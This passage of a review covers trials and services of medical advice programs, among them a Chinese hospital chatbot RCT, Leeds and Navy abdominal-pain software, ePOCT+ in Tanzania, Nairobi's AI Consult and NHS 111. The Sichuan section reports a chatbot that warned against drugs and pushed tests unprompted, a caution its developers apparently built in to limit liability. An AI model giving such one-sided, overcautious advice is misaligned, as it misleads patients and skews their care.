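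When patients booked online with one of 117 doctors, Chen and colleagues randomly gave half of them a link to a chatbot that would discuss their symptoms before the visit. The analysis covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients with a link used the chatbot before only 17 percent of their visits. The researchers compared everyone who had received the link with everyone who had not, because those who used the chatbot were younger than the rest and more often male and employed, which would have made a comparison of users with non-users misleading.

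They then used the take-up rate to estimate the effect on the patients who used the chatbot. If offering it reduced prescriptions by 4.6 percentage points and 17 percent of patients used it, the reduction among users must have been about 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or 27 points. The table shows both estimates. Of all visits, 87 percent led to a prescription and 23 percent to a diagnostic test.

| Share of visits with | Effect of offering the chatbot | Estimated effect of using it |
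|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Diagnostic test | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The right-hand column is less certain than the left because it assumes that the offer had no effect on people who ignored the chatbot. Most conversations were very short, averaging about 1.25 messages from the patient, and a drop of 27 points would be remarkable for such brief exchanges. The hospital had also sent patients a separate message encouraging them to use the chatbot before the visit. If this message led some non-users to think about their symptoms or prepare questions, the chatbot's own effect was smaller.

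The changes in care matched the chatbot's advice. The chatbot usually brought up drugs and tests itself. It mentioned drugs in 59 percent of its replies, while patients mentioned them in 11 percent of their messages. When it mentioned antibiotics, it added a warning 88 percent of the time, for example about side effects or taking them without a doctor's advice. When it mentioned diagnostic tests, it recommended them without a warning 94.5 percent of the time.

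Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to caution that developers build in to limit their legal liability. On this account, a developer risks blame if a recommended drug harms someone but does not pay for an unnecessary test. Patients then bring the cautious advice to their appointments, and some doctors follow it. Consistent with this, the effects were much stronger among doctors who had said they were open to what patients learned elsewhere than among those who thought patients should strictly follow their doctor.

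The experiment provides good evidence that the chatbot changed the patients' care, and the conversations make it plausible that its one-sided advice was the reason. The legal motive is harder to establish, because there are also sound medical reasons for a chatbot that cannot examine anyone to leave the choice of drug to a doctor and suggest a test. Chen and colleagues reply that six other models, given the same first messages, varied widely in their caution. They recommended drugs without a warning in 10 to 56 percent of mentions, a range that is hard to explain if medical evidence alone determined their answers. But this variation shows only that developers' choices make a difference, not why they made them. To measure the effect of the caution itself, researchers would have to compare patients given a cautious chatbot with patients given a less cautious one, whereas this experiment compared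 patients who had the chatbot with patients who did not.

It is unclear whether patients benefited. Chinese hospitals prescribe too many antibiotics, so some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, but patients may have needed others. Total spending did not change significantly. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, though their only measure was how many patients came back to the same hospital within two weeks. That number fell slightly, with borderline statistical significance. Patients could have recovered faster, but those who got worse might also have gone to a different hospital or decided not to repeat a long and expensive journey.

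In a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of patients who had been offered the chatbot intended to follow their doctor's advice fully, compared with about 90 percent of the others. However, only 13 percent of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show no clear difference in how many bought the prescribed drugs or had the tests. Doctors whose patients could use the chatbot tended to find these patients clearer about their symptoms but less likely to follow advice. Only 171 doctors answered, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

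Some of the chatbot's influence may have lasted beyond the appointment, after which the link stopped working. When the same patients came back to the hospital between October and December, those who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a test, though this result is also borderline and patients may have used other chatbots in the meantime. The effect on prescriptions had disappeared.

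Every patient in the analysis saw a doctor, and the chatbot did not make people more likely to miss their appointments, so the experiment does not test unchecked advice. But it raises a doubt about the doctor's check. A doctor is a less independent safeguard if the patient arrives with the program's opinion and the doctor adjusts the treatment to suit it. In Sichuan such adjustments may often have prevented an unnecessary antibiotic, but with worse advice they could lead the doctor to repeat the program's mistake.

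### Patients who act on the advice alone

None of these four trials shows what happens to the health of people who follow a chatbot's advice and see no doctor. A study by Cotte and colleagues comes somewhat closer because it looked at what people did after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, reports that patients were less uncertain after using it and made more appropriate use of care. These findings are more relevant to a lay user than a list of five diagnoses. But appropriate use of care is not the same as better health, since someone can sensibly decide to stay at home and then become seriously ill.

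Google is also running a larger trial with Included Health, an American telemedicine company. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) describes it as a nationwide randomized study of conversational AI in virtual care, announced in February 2026. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* calls the study ongoing. It will provide the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. But because it takes place within a telemedicine service, clinicians will probably see many of the patients, so the results may again apply more to chatbots that work alongside doctors than to those that people use alone.

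A trial of advice alone would be difficult, partly for ethical reasons. Researchers who learn that a chatbot has told someone with a heart attack to rest can hardly just record the outcome. The Boston study dealt with this by having a physician ready to step in, but a trial of advice alone would need to study what happens without that check.

The second is the number of people required, because serious harm is rare among people with everyday complaints. Suppose delayed care seriously harmed 1 in 1,000 people who decided for themselves and 2 in 1,000 who used a chatbot. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase. These rates are invented, but they show why even the Sichuan experiment, with nearly 12,000 visits, could have missed a serious danger.

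Researchers could still use that experiment's method. Many people already use chatbots for their health, so a trial would not have to stop anyone from seeing a doctor. A health insurer or national health service could offer a chatbot to a random half of its members before they book an appointment, and use medical records to count emergency admissions and deaths in both halves. The records would include people who never contacted a doctor about their symptoms until they collapsed. As in Sichuan, though, low take-up would dilute any measured effect. If only 17 percent of members used the chatbot, the trial would need about 35 times as many people to detect the same harm among users as it would if everyone used it.

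## Trials with paramedics, nurses and clinical officers

Health workers keep records, so researchers can usually trace patients afterwards, including those who went home. Several trials with non-physician health workers therefore followed patients for days or weeks after the program gave its advice. One of the earliest programs made available to these workers began as a tool for surgeons.

### From surgeons in Leeds to corpsmen at sea

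Around 1970 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a program for acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that began within the past week. Instead of rules, its knowledge base held figures from earlier patients: how common each disease was, and how often people with that disease had each symptom or sign. To diagnose a new patient, the program used Bayes' theorem on several diseases at once. It calculated a score for each disease and then scaled the scores to add up to 100 percent:

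score = share of past patients with the disease × share of those who had finding 1 × share who had finding 2 × ...

In 1971, 49 percent of the patients in the Leeds test had non-specific pain, for which doctors find no cause needing surgery, and 28 percent had appendicitis. Suppose, using invented figures, that 75 percent of people with appendicitis are tender in the lower right of the abdomen and 70 percent tense their muscles when touched there, compared with 25 and 15 percent of people with non-specific pain. For a patient with both signs, appendicitis scores 0.28 × 0.75 × 0.70, or 0.147, and non-specific pain scores 0.49 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.018. If these were the only possible diagnoses, the probability of appendicitis would be 89 percent. The calculation accounts for how common each condition is, but it treats the two signs as independent within each condition, so it gives probabilities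 too close to 0 or 100 percent when the signs tend to occur together.

The 1971 test covered 304 patients in one surgical unit. The program used the findings of registrars, who are doctors training as specialists. The disease it ranked as most probable matched the final diagnosis in 91.8 percent of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 percent.

The program was much less accurate in two larger trials in the 1980s. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) describes a trial in eight English hospitals with 16,737 patients. The program now compared each patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries, and it was right in 68 percent of the cases that doctors entered. Even so, care improved after the hospitals installed it. The first doctor to see the patient, usually a junior, was right 45.6 percent of the time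 before and 65.3 percent after. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before the operation fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Deaths also fell, from 1.20 to 0.92 percent, but that could be chance.

The trial compared one period with another, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed to the gain. Part of the gain also came from doctors recording an initial diagnosis more often. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of cases without one fell from 14 percent before the trial to 2 percent.

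In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues measured the effect of the computer separately from that of the accompanying printed form, which listed what to ask and examine. Doctors who had only the form improved from 45.7 to 56.7 percent. Those who had both the form and the computer reached 64.8 percent, so the form accounted for more than half of the improvement.

*How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (Sutton, 1989) reports less favourable results from three Scottish hospitals. In 6,962 cases, the program was right 48 to 59 percent of the time and the doctors 65 percent. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain. The English and Scottish results can both be right, because Sutton compared the program with doctors, while the English trial measured doctors who had the program, the form and some encouragement. A program that is less accurate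 than its user can still help if it makes the user examine the patient properly, but it is riskier for a user who cannot tell when it is wrong.

The US Naval Submarine Medical Research Laboratory adapted the Leeds program for hospital corpsmen, to run on a desktop computer that submarines already carried. On a nuclear submarine, a corpsman is the only source of medical care, has no X-ray machine and usually cannot consult anyone ashore. Abdominal pain was the most common reason for considering evacuation by helicopter, which is dangerous and can end the mission.

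Ryack, Henderson and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of a Computer Based Medical Diagnostic/Information System for Nuclear Submarines*, tested the system in the emergency room of a naval hospital in San Diego. Corpsmen near the end of their training had about eight hours of instruction, examined patients and filled in the data sheets. In 133 cases with a confirmed diagnosis, the program was right in 61.6 percent using the corpsmen's findings, and the hospital's physicians were right in 73.7 percent. The physicians recognized every case of appendicitis, while the program recognized 77.8 percent. Had these patients been at sea, following the program would have wrongly kept 5.3 percent of them aboard and unnecessarily evacuated 18 percent, compared with 0.6 percent and about 10 percent under the physicians' diagnoses. Ryack and colleagues expected few of these unnecessary evacuations in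 practice, because corpsmen normally watch a patient for a while before evacuating.

A submarine has no physician, so it is fairer to compare the program with a corpsman working without it. At a Navy clinic in Virginia, unaided corpsmen were right 83.3 percent of the time, but this figure is a poor basis for comparison. About 83 percent of the patients had non-specific pain, so a corpsman who gave everybody that diagnosis would have scored the same. For appendicitis, kidney stones and indigestion, the corpsmen were right only 28.6 percent of the time, while the program had been right 61.3 percent of the time on specific diseases in San Diego. This is encouraging but weak evidence for the program, because the two hospitals saw different patients and the corpsmen's percentage works out at two patients out of seven.

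Ryack and colleagues thought the corpsmen in San Diego had probably not elicited and recorded the findings well enough, because they had little clinical experience. They also pointed out that the Leeds figures came from people of all ages, most of whom a doctor had already examined and referred to hospital. If 83 percent of sailors with abdominal pain at sea had non-specific pain and 5 percent had appendicitis, the two signs in the example above would make appendicitis only 46 percent likely, instead of 89 percent.

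The Navy therefore modified the program for submariners before trying it at sea. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain* (Osborne, 1983) covers the first 15 months. Of 103 submarines, 51 had the program and 52 had only the data sheet and a reference manual. The corpsmen reported 30 cases. Researchers who visited the submarines and read the sick-call logs found that 80 to 90 percent of cases had gone unreported, largely because of the paperwork and worries about how the Navy would use the data.

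In the 18 fully documented cases from submarines with the program, the program and the corpsman agreed 17 times and each was right 13 times, so the program can hardly have changed much. Several corpsmen told Osborne that they found the agreement reassuring, and he considered this valuable. In one of the 17 cases, the corpsman and the program both classed a man with a bleeding ulcer as having non-specific pain. The program had no category for a bleeding ulcer. The man was vomiting blood, which the corpsman knew was serious whatever the diagnosis, so he recommended evacuation. The patient needed several units of blood ashore and recovered. A lay user might have been reassured by the program's diagnosis.

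Osborne doubted that enough cases would ever arrive to validate the program. The laboratory kept developing it and issued a user's manual, *ABDX* (Southerland and Fisherkeller, 1987), four years later.

### Paramedics who seldom opened the program

Ambulance paramedics in Britain usually take older people to hospital after a fall unless the patient refuses. Many of these patients do not need an emergency department. Paramedics can instead leave them at home and refer them to a community falls service, which typically makes contact within a week and tries to prevent another fall.

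In *Support and Assessment for Fall Emergency Referrals (SAFER 1)* (2014), Snooks, Carter and colleagues gave a randomly chosen half of 42 volunteer paramedics a tablet computer with a program to help them decide how to care for older people who had fallen. The analysis covers 779 patients aged 65 or over. Paramedics who had the program used it for only 54 of their 436 patients (12.4 percent), and one paramedic accounted for 22 of those uses. They used it for 24 percent of patients in the ambulance service that already had electronic records, but for 2 percent in the service that was introducing them during the trial, where tablets failed and lost their signal.

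Paramedics with the program still referred 9.6 percent of patients to falls services, about twice the control group's 5.0 percent. But they had not used the program on 30 of the 42 patients they referred. Snooks and colleagues suggest that the training, or occasional use of the program, had changed how the paramedics worked in general. The trial is therefore decent evidence for training paramedics and reminding them that falls services exist, but weak evidence for the program's advice.

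Within a month, 34.6 percent of patients in the program group and 29.1 percent of the control group had made another emergency call, gone back to an emergency department, been admitted urgently or died. Snooks and colleagues conclude that safety did not differ, since a gap this size could be chance. However, the results are consistent with anything from 7 percent lower odds of a further emergency to 72 percent higher odds, so the trial did not rule out a real increase.

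When paramedics opened the program, they left 65 percent of patients at home, compared with 39 percent when they had it but did not open it. The program may not have persuaded them to do so, since Snooks and colleagues cite evidence that ambulance crews sometimes decide to leave a patient at home and then use the protocol to justify the decision.

The review *Ambulance responses to older adults who have fallen* describes a service in Wake County, North Carolina, where paramedics sorted assisted-living residents into three groups after a fall: those to take to hospital, those to leave at home, and uncertain cases to discuss with a physician. Of the 239 people they discussed with a physician, 20 percent went to hospital, and half of those needed urgent care. Staff judged that four people in the group to leave at home needed urgent care for reasons beyond the fall. Limiting the doctor's check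 to uncertain cases saves much of the doctor's time, but it depends on paramedics recognizing those cases.

### Fewer antibiotics for children in Tanzania

Nurses and clinical officers provide most primary care in Tanzania, and more than half of sick children who visit a health facility receive antibiotics. Most of these prescriptions are unnecessary and help bacteria become resistant. The World Health Organization's guidelines for treating sick children (the Integrated Management of Childhood Illness) have long been a paper chart book, and researchers have turned them into programs for phones and tablets. One of these programs, ALMANACH, relied on symptoms and signs. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* describes a trial in nine clinics in Dar es Salaam that compared ALMANACH with e-POCT, a newer program that also used blood tests.

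Its successor, ePOCT+, covers more ages and illnesses. It shows the health worker which symptoms and signs to check and when to test for malaria, anemia, low oxygen or C-reactive protein, a blood protein that rises with inflammation and helps identify serious bacterial infections. It then proposes a diagnosis and treatment, which the worker can reject. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 20 Tanzanian health facilities to ePOCT+ and 20 to usual care, and included 44,306 consultations with children.

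| | ePOCT+ | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic at the first visit | 23.2% | 70.1% |
| Not cured or improved after a week, or unplanned hospital stay | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Unplanned hospital stay at least a day later | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Died within a week | 9 children | 11 children |

Staff used ePOCT+ in 76 percent of consultations, and the antibiotic figure excludes the rest. Even if staff had given an antibiotic to every child they treated without it, the gap in prescribing would still have been 34 percentage points. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept treatment failures up to 30 percent more common than with usual care, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 10 percent. Deaths were too rare to compare, and the researchers could not reach the families in about 15 percent of cases.

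Research assistants also sat in on 450 consultations with children under five for *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm* (Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, 2024). According to the review *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, the assistants saw staff prescribe antibiotics to 37.3 percent of children in facilities with ePOCT+ and 76.4 percent elsewhere. The difference is large, but smaller than in the staff's own records. The observed children's younger age may explain some of the discrepancy, and some prescriptions may have gone unrecorded.

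Besides the program, the facilities received the tests, a visit from a mentor every two or three months, several messages or calls a month, and charts comparing their prescribing with that of other facilities. The trial cannot show how much each part contributed. Tan and colleagues note that similar programs in routine use in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso and South Africa reduced antibiotic prescribing less or not at all. They list differences in the tests, the mentoring, the amount of malaria and the skill of the staff as possible reasons. A health ministry that adopted only the software would probably get results closer to those in these four countries.

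### Better notes in Nairobi, but no clear gain for patients

ePOCT+ leads the consultation. AI Consult, a program at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, stays in the background and looks for mistakes. Penda's clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship, and see patients of every age. Each time an officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the record system sends the notes so far to an LLM, together with a summary of Kenyan guidelines. The LLM returns one of three colors. Green means no concern. Yellow puts a bell on the screen, which the officer may ignore. Red opens a warning that the officer has to acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes the decision.

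Penda adopted this design after an earlier version, which worked only on request, was used in about 60 percent of visits. Penda also tested alerts that appeared only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The LLM also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but officers could not have acted on every one, so Penda made the LLM more lenient.

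*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared officers with and without AI Consult over 39,849 visits. Its authors work for Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o ran the tool. Independent physicians read the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half.

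Many visits contained errors, but when Penda telephoned the patients, only 4.3 percent of the group without the tool were not feeling better, against 3.8 percent of the group with it. This difference could be due to chance. Most people with a cold or a mild infection recover even if the officer prescribes the wrong treatment. The physicians were also judging notes, and a program that prompts officers for missing details will lead them to write fuller notes whether or not the care is better.

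*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial of the same tool by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days, with recovery as the main measure.

| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
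| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Antibiotics for patients with a fever of 38 °C or more | 76% | 79% |
| Newly diagnosed high blood pressure, treatment started | 17% | 23.5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. In Kawangware, for example, officers with the tool saw 329 patients and those without it saw 24, while in Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, with a range from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. Their best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the true benefit may be zero. The LLM cost four cents per patient, so if the best estimate is right, its fees came to about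 $8 for each failure avoided.

The trial confirmed that AI Consult improved the clinical officers' notes. Experts were considerably more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the tool. But better notes are a poor substitute for measuring whether patients recover.

One reason for the small effect may be that officers often did not follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the officer's choice was justified only 28 percent of the time. Since most of the advice was sound, the unjustified choices must mostly have been failures to follow it. The officers were supposed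 to protect patients from the tool's mistakes, but more often they failed to act on its good advice.

The comparison was also demanding. Penda had used simpler reminder programs since 2019 and the first version of AI Consult since 2024, so officers in the control group had probably already learned from them. The tool might help more in an ordinary government clinic, or less if nobody there had time to read the alerts.

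### What a trained worker adds

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold until the tool showed a yellow alert suggesting that she check his heart, because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The diagnosis depended on someone measuring the boy's heart rate, Njeri recognizing the murmur and the specialist accepting her referral. A parent typing the same symptoms into a chatbot at home could not have done any of this. This is only one case, so it does not show how often such alerts lead to a diagnosis.

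Trained workers do not always examine the patient fully, though. In the observed Tanzanian consultations, staff without ePOCT+ checked an average of 26 percent of 14 important symptoms and signs, and staff with it checked 46 percent. The form in the English hospitals had a similar effect on junior doctors. These programs may help largely by getting people to do an examination they already know how to do, which would not help a lay user who has not learned how.

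The services that employ these workers also have procedures that do not depend on the program. Submarine corpsmen observe a patient before calling for a helicopter, and paramedics in Wake County telephone a physician when the protocol requires it. Such rules give workers time to notice that an answer was wrong. Someone alone at home could also watch the illness, but would have to know which changes are dangerous.

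These advantages are smaller for workers with less training. Clinical officers study for two to four years, while community health workers in many African and South Asian villages have had weeks or months of training. These community health workers may be able to count a child's breaths and do a malaria test but not recognize a heart murmur. The results from Tanzania and Nairobi may not apply to them, so a program for them would need its own trial.

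### Whether the programs help where doctors are scarce

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the average wealthy country, according to Agweyu and colleagues. They also report that, in poorer countries, 60 percent of the deaths that health care could have prevented are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. A program that improved care in clinics could therefore, in principle, save many lives.

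The Tanzanian and Kenyan trials both made the relevant comparison, between workers who used a program and similar workers who had none. The Tanzanian result is the stronger of the two, but the children recovered no more often than before. The benefit is mainly to the public, because bacteria will become resistant more slowly. Babies under two months may have benefited directly, since they had about 39 percent fewer treatment failures with ePOCT+, but this result was borderline and came from one of several subgroups. The Kenyan trial suggests a small benefit at most. Neither trial compared the workers with doctors, so neither supports the hope of Maxmen and others that a medic with a computer could take a doctor's place.

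Workers who rely on a program might lose skills or never acquire them, but some evidence so far suggests the opposite. During the 2025 study in Nairobi, the share of visits in which an officer's first notes set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent, so officers were apparently learning to avoid mistakes before the program pointed them out. British paramedics likewise referred more patients even when they did not open the program. But officers may partly have learned what to type to avoid alerts, and these studies lasted only months. To measure lost skill, researchers would have to switch the program off after a few years and compare its users with colleagues who never had it. Power cuts already switch programs off at times. In the Tanzanian trial, they occurred on 6 percent of days in both groups of facilities, even though the researchers had supplied batteries or solar power where needed.

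Advice is also less useful when a clinic lacks supplies. Before the trial, the facilities that later used ePOCT+ had on average only 56 percent of the items on a standard checklist for treating children. The researchers brought tests, tablets, thermometers and, where necessary, gloves. Cutting unnecessary prescriptions should leave more antibiotics for the children who need them. In Nairobi, too, much care stopped after the officer had recognized a problem. Officers classed about half of the adults they assessed as being at risk of diabetes, but tested only about 5 percent of those at risk, with or without AI Consult. About four-fifths of the patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure did not start treatment. The figures do not show whether the reason was cost, missing tests or the patients' own wishes, but better diagnosis would not change any of these.

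The case for using these programs in remote regions seems weakest on referral. Staff using ePOCT+ recognized more severe illness than staff providing usual care and, after statistical adjustment, were about twice as likely to refer a child to hospital. Yet only 17 percent of the children they referred were hospitalized in the following week, compared with 20 percent of those referred under usual care. Some of the others may have reached a hospital and been sent home after an examination. Others may never have gone because their families could not find or pay for transport, and for the severely ill children among them, the program's correct advice made no difference. The trial did not distinguish between these two groups.

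## Services in use: telephone lines, kiosks, symptom checkers and chatbots

Outside research trials, millions of people get advice from medical programs without a doctor checking it first. Most either phone a service whose staff read questions from a screen or use a website or chatbot at home. Few use anything like the shop disks and library terminals that Michie and Johnston described in 1984.

### What became of the terminals

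Videotex, which combined a telephone line with a television screen, reached the British public in 1979 as a service called Prestel. Few households subscribed, and the web replaced it in the 1990s. Shops sold medical programs for home computers, including the simple question-and-answer ones that Trappl described, but free websites have since replaced them.

In the 1990s Edwin Iliff, an American physician, patented a telephone system for giving medical advice without a nurse. His patent, *Computerized medical diagnostic and treatment advice system*, describes a computer that would question callers, recognize their answers and advise them on about a hundred common problems at any hour. People could get the same advice from a version for personal computers. Iliff wanted the system to give better advice than an on-call doctor who did not know the patient, and to cost less than services such as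 Ask-A-Nurse, which paid a nurse to take every call.

Iliff also tried to make the computer detect when a caller was confused, which a nurse does without thinking. If the complaint could affect consciousness, or if the caller's answers conflicted, the computer would ask a question with a known answer, score the reply, and continue with the diagnosis only if the score was high enough. The design was thoughtful, but an inventor can get a patent without showing that patients do well with the invention.

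Walk-in kiosks came closest to the coin-operated terminal. In November 2023 Forward, a San Francisco company that ran clinics, introduced the CarePod, a booth for malls, gyms and offices where members could have scans and blood tests with no staff present. Forward closed a year later. Former employees told Business Insider about failed blood draws, people getting stuck inside, and landlords who did not want the booths. These were mostly problems with running an unattended machine in a public place. Too few people used the booths to show whether the medical advice was good.

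### How NHS Pathways leads a call

In the largest long-running service, NHS 111, call handlers use a program called NHS Pathways while they talk to callers. Anyone in England can call free, day or night, about an urgent problem that does not seem to be an emergency. The call handlers are trained to use the program but have no clinical training, so they are neither lay users nor health workers. According to NHS England's *NHS Pathways is a class 1 medical device*, the program has been in use since 2005, and half of England's ambulance services also use it.

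According to NHS England's *How it works*, the call handler first asks about consciousness, breathing, choking and fits. Callers can say at once that the patient is having a heart attack, a stroke or another well-known emergency, because people who name these conditions are usually right. If the answers are serious enough, the program sends an ambulance without further questions.

Otherwise the call handler opens a picture of a body matching the patient's age and sex, and selects the area with the worst symptom. Each answer determines the next question. Questions about the most dangerous possibilities come first, so a long series generally means a milder problem. The call ends with a disposition and a time limit, such as contacting a family doctor within six hours. NHS Pathways only has to rule out the need for faster care, and unlike MYCIN, it does not name the disease.

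A clinician, usually a nurse or paramedic, takes over when a call becomes too complex for the call handler to triage safely. Call handlers should also ask a clinician for advice if the caller cannot say which symptom is the main one. Clinicians can recheck a finished call in a part of the program that call handlers cannot open. In the NHS 111 pilots, call handlers referred to a nurse 28 percent of the calls they triaged, according to BMJ's *NHS 111 increases ambulance and urgent and emergency care use* (2013). Many callers therefore get some kind of check, though seldom from a doctor.

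Since 2017, people have also been able to answer the questions themselves on NHS 111 online. The NHS tells visitors that the website uses the same algorithm as the telephone service and will not give them a diagnosis. Users have to find their main symptom among about 120 topics, with nobody to rephrase a question. *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service* gives the results of the 661,987 sessions completed in April 2024. About 21 percent ended with an ambulance or emergency treatment, 43 percent with primary care (mainly a family doctor), and only 8 percent with self-care.

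### Whether NHS 111 relieved emergency services

The health service hoped that NHS 111 would direct people away from ambulances and emergency departments. *Impact of the urgent care telephone service NHS 111 pilot sites* (2013) compared four pilot areas with three areas that did not yet have NHS 111. In the first year, ambulance incidents rose by 2.9 percent (plausible range 1.0 to 4.8 percent). Visits to emergency departments did not change overall. Calls to NHS Direct, the telephone line that NHS 111 was replacing, fell by 19.3 percent. But total use of urgent and emergency services rose in every pilot area, so the new line may have created demand as well as redirecting it.

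Cautious triage is one possible reason. About half of all NHS 111 calls now go to another provider for clinical attention. *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) studied nearly 99,000 of these calls that nurses reassessed. The nurses lowered the urgency of 74 percent and raised it for 12 percent. Of the calls first marked for care within an hour, they lowered the urgency of 92 percent and moved 17 percent down to self-care.

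The second assessment also found possible under-triage. The nurses decided that 9 percent of the patients who had been advised to seek care within 24 hours needed emergency care or attention within two hours. They were most likely to raise the urgency of calls about chest pain and breathlessness.

The nurses' answers are not a reliable standard either. Although they all used the same software, the odds of choosing urgent care differed 55-fold between nurses near the two ends of the range, as if one nurse chose it for 12 percent of similar calls and another for 88 percent. Sexton and colleagues did not follow the patients, so they could not tell which nurse was right. Symptoms may also have changed between the two calls.

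In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber, using linked hospital records. Clinicians recommended care at home in 31 percent of the calls they dealt with, compared with 0.9 percent for call handlers alone. Within two days, 15 percent of the children in the clinicians' group and 22 percent of the others had gone to an emergency department.

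The calls were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have had different illnesses. But the researchers found no sign that more of the children whom clinicians kept at home ended up in hospital, as would be expected if the clinicians had simply taken more risks. These children were somewhat less likely to enter hospital later in the week by a route other than an early emergency visit. The results suggest that clinical training makes advice to stay at home safer as well as more common.

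### What callers do after the call

For adults, *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) linked 3.6 million calls from the same region to emergency department visits over the next 48 hours. The last two columns of the table are shares of those who went to an emergency department.

| Outcome of the call | Calls | Went to an emergency department | Admitted to hospital | Classed as non-urgent |
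|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | 417,537 | 69.7% | 50.9% | 5.2% |
| Go to the emergency department | 241,174 | 68.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| Primary care, community care or self-care | 2,767,106 | 10.5% | 36.7% | 11.7% |

Almost a third of the people whom NHS 111 told to go to an emergency department did not go to one that the study covered. Hospitals admitted a larger share of the people who went to an emergency department after less urgent advice than of those whom NHS 111 had sent there. The researchers concluded that the service mis-triages many hundreds of thousands of cases a year.

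That conclusion goes too far. Some callers may have followed the advice to see a family doctor within two hours, and the doctor may then have sent them to hospital. The study had no family doctors' records, so it could not distinguish these callers from those who ignored the advice. Other patients became worse after the call. People who go to hospital against advice are also likely to be the sickest of those who received it, and those admitted made up only 3.8 percent of everyone given that advice. The advice must have been wrong for some of those admitted, but these records cannot show how many.

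Self-care advice is particularly hard to study because the adult records put people who hung up before hearing any recommendation in the same category. Of the whole category, 18.2 percent went to an emergency department, compared with 8.5 percent of those advised to seek primary or community care. This difference does not show that callers are especially unwilling to follow advice to stay at home, because some of them never received it.

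In London, callers followed the advice in only 49 percent of calls, according to *To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022). The figure was 81 percent when the advice was self-care and 35 percent when it was to use primary care. Both figures depend heavily on what the records contained. The records covered family doctors only outside normal hours, so a caller who saw their own doctor the next morning appeared to have done nothing. This counted as following self-care advice but not as following advice to see a doctor. The advice itself was missing from two-thirds of the records.

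In the children's study, the odds of going to an emergency department after advice to stay at home were 36 percent lower if a clinician had been involved. Parents may trust clinicians more, or clinicians may explain better what to watch for. Clinicians may also be better at choosing which children can safely stay at home, so that fewer parents later had a reason to go.

### How often telephone triage misses serious illness

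Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, traced what happened to 40,261 adults who called NHS 111 in Yorkshire and nearby areas between March and June 2020, including those who stayed at home. They used hospital records and death registrations to find everyone who died or needed support for failing organs within 30 days.

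Of the callers, 1,200 (3 percent) died or needed organ support. NHS 111 had treated 74.2 percent of them as urgent at their first call, meaning it sent an ambulance, told them to go to an emergency department or arranged an assessment within four hours. The other 310 had received less urgent advice and made up 1.3 percent of everyone given such advice. The service also treated as urgent more than 15,000 people who neither died nor needed organ support.

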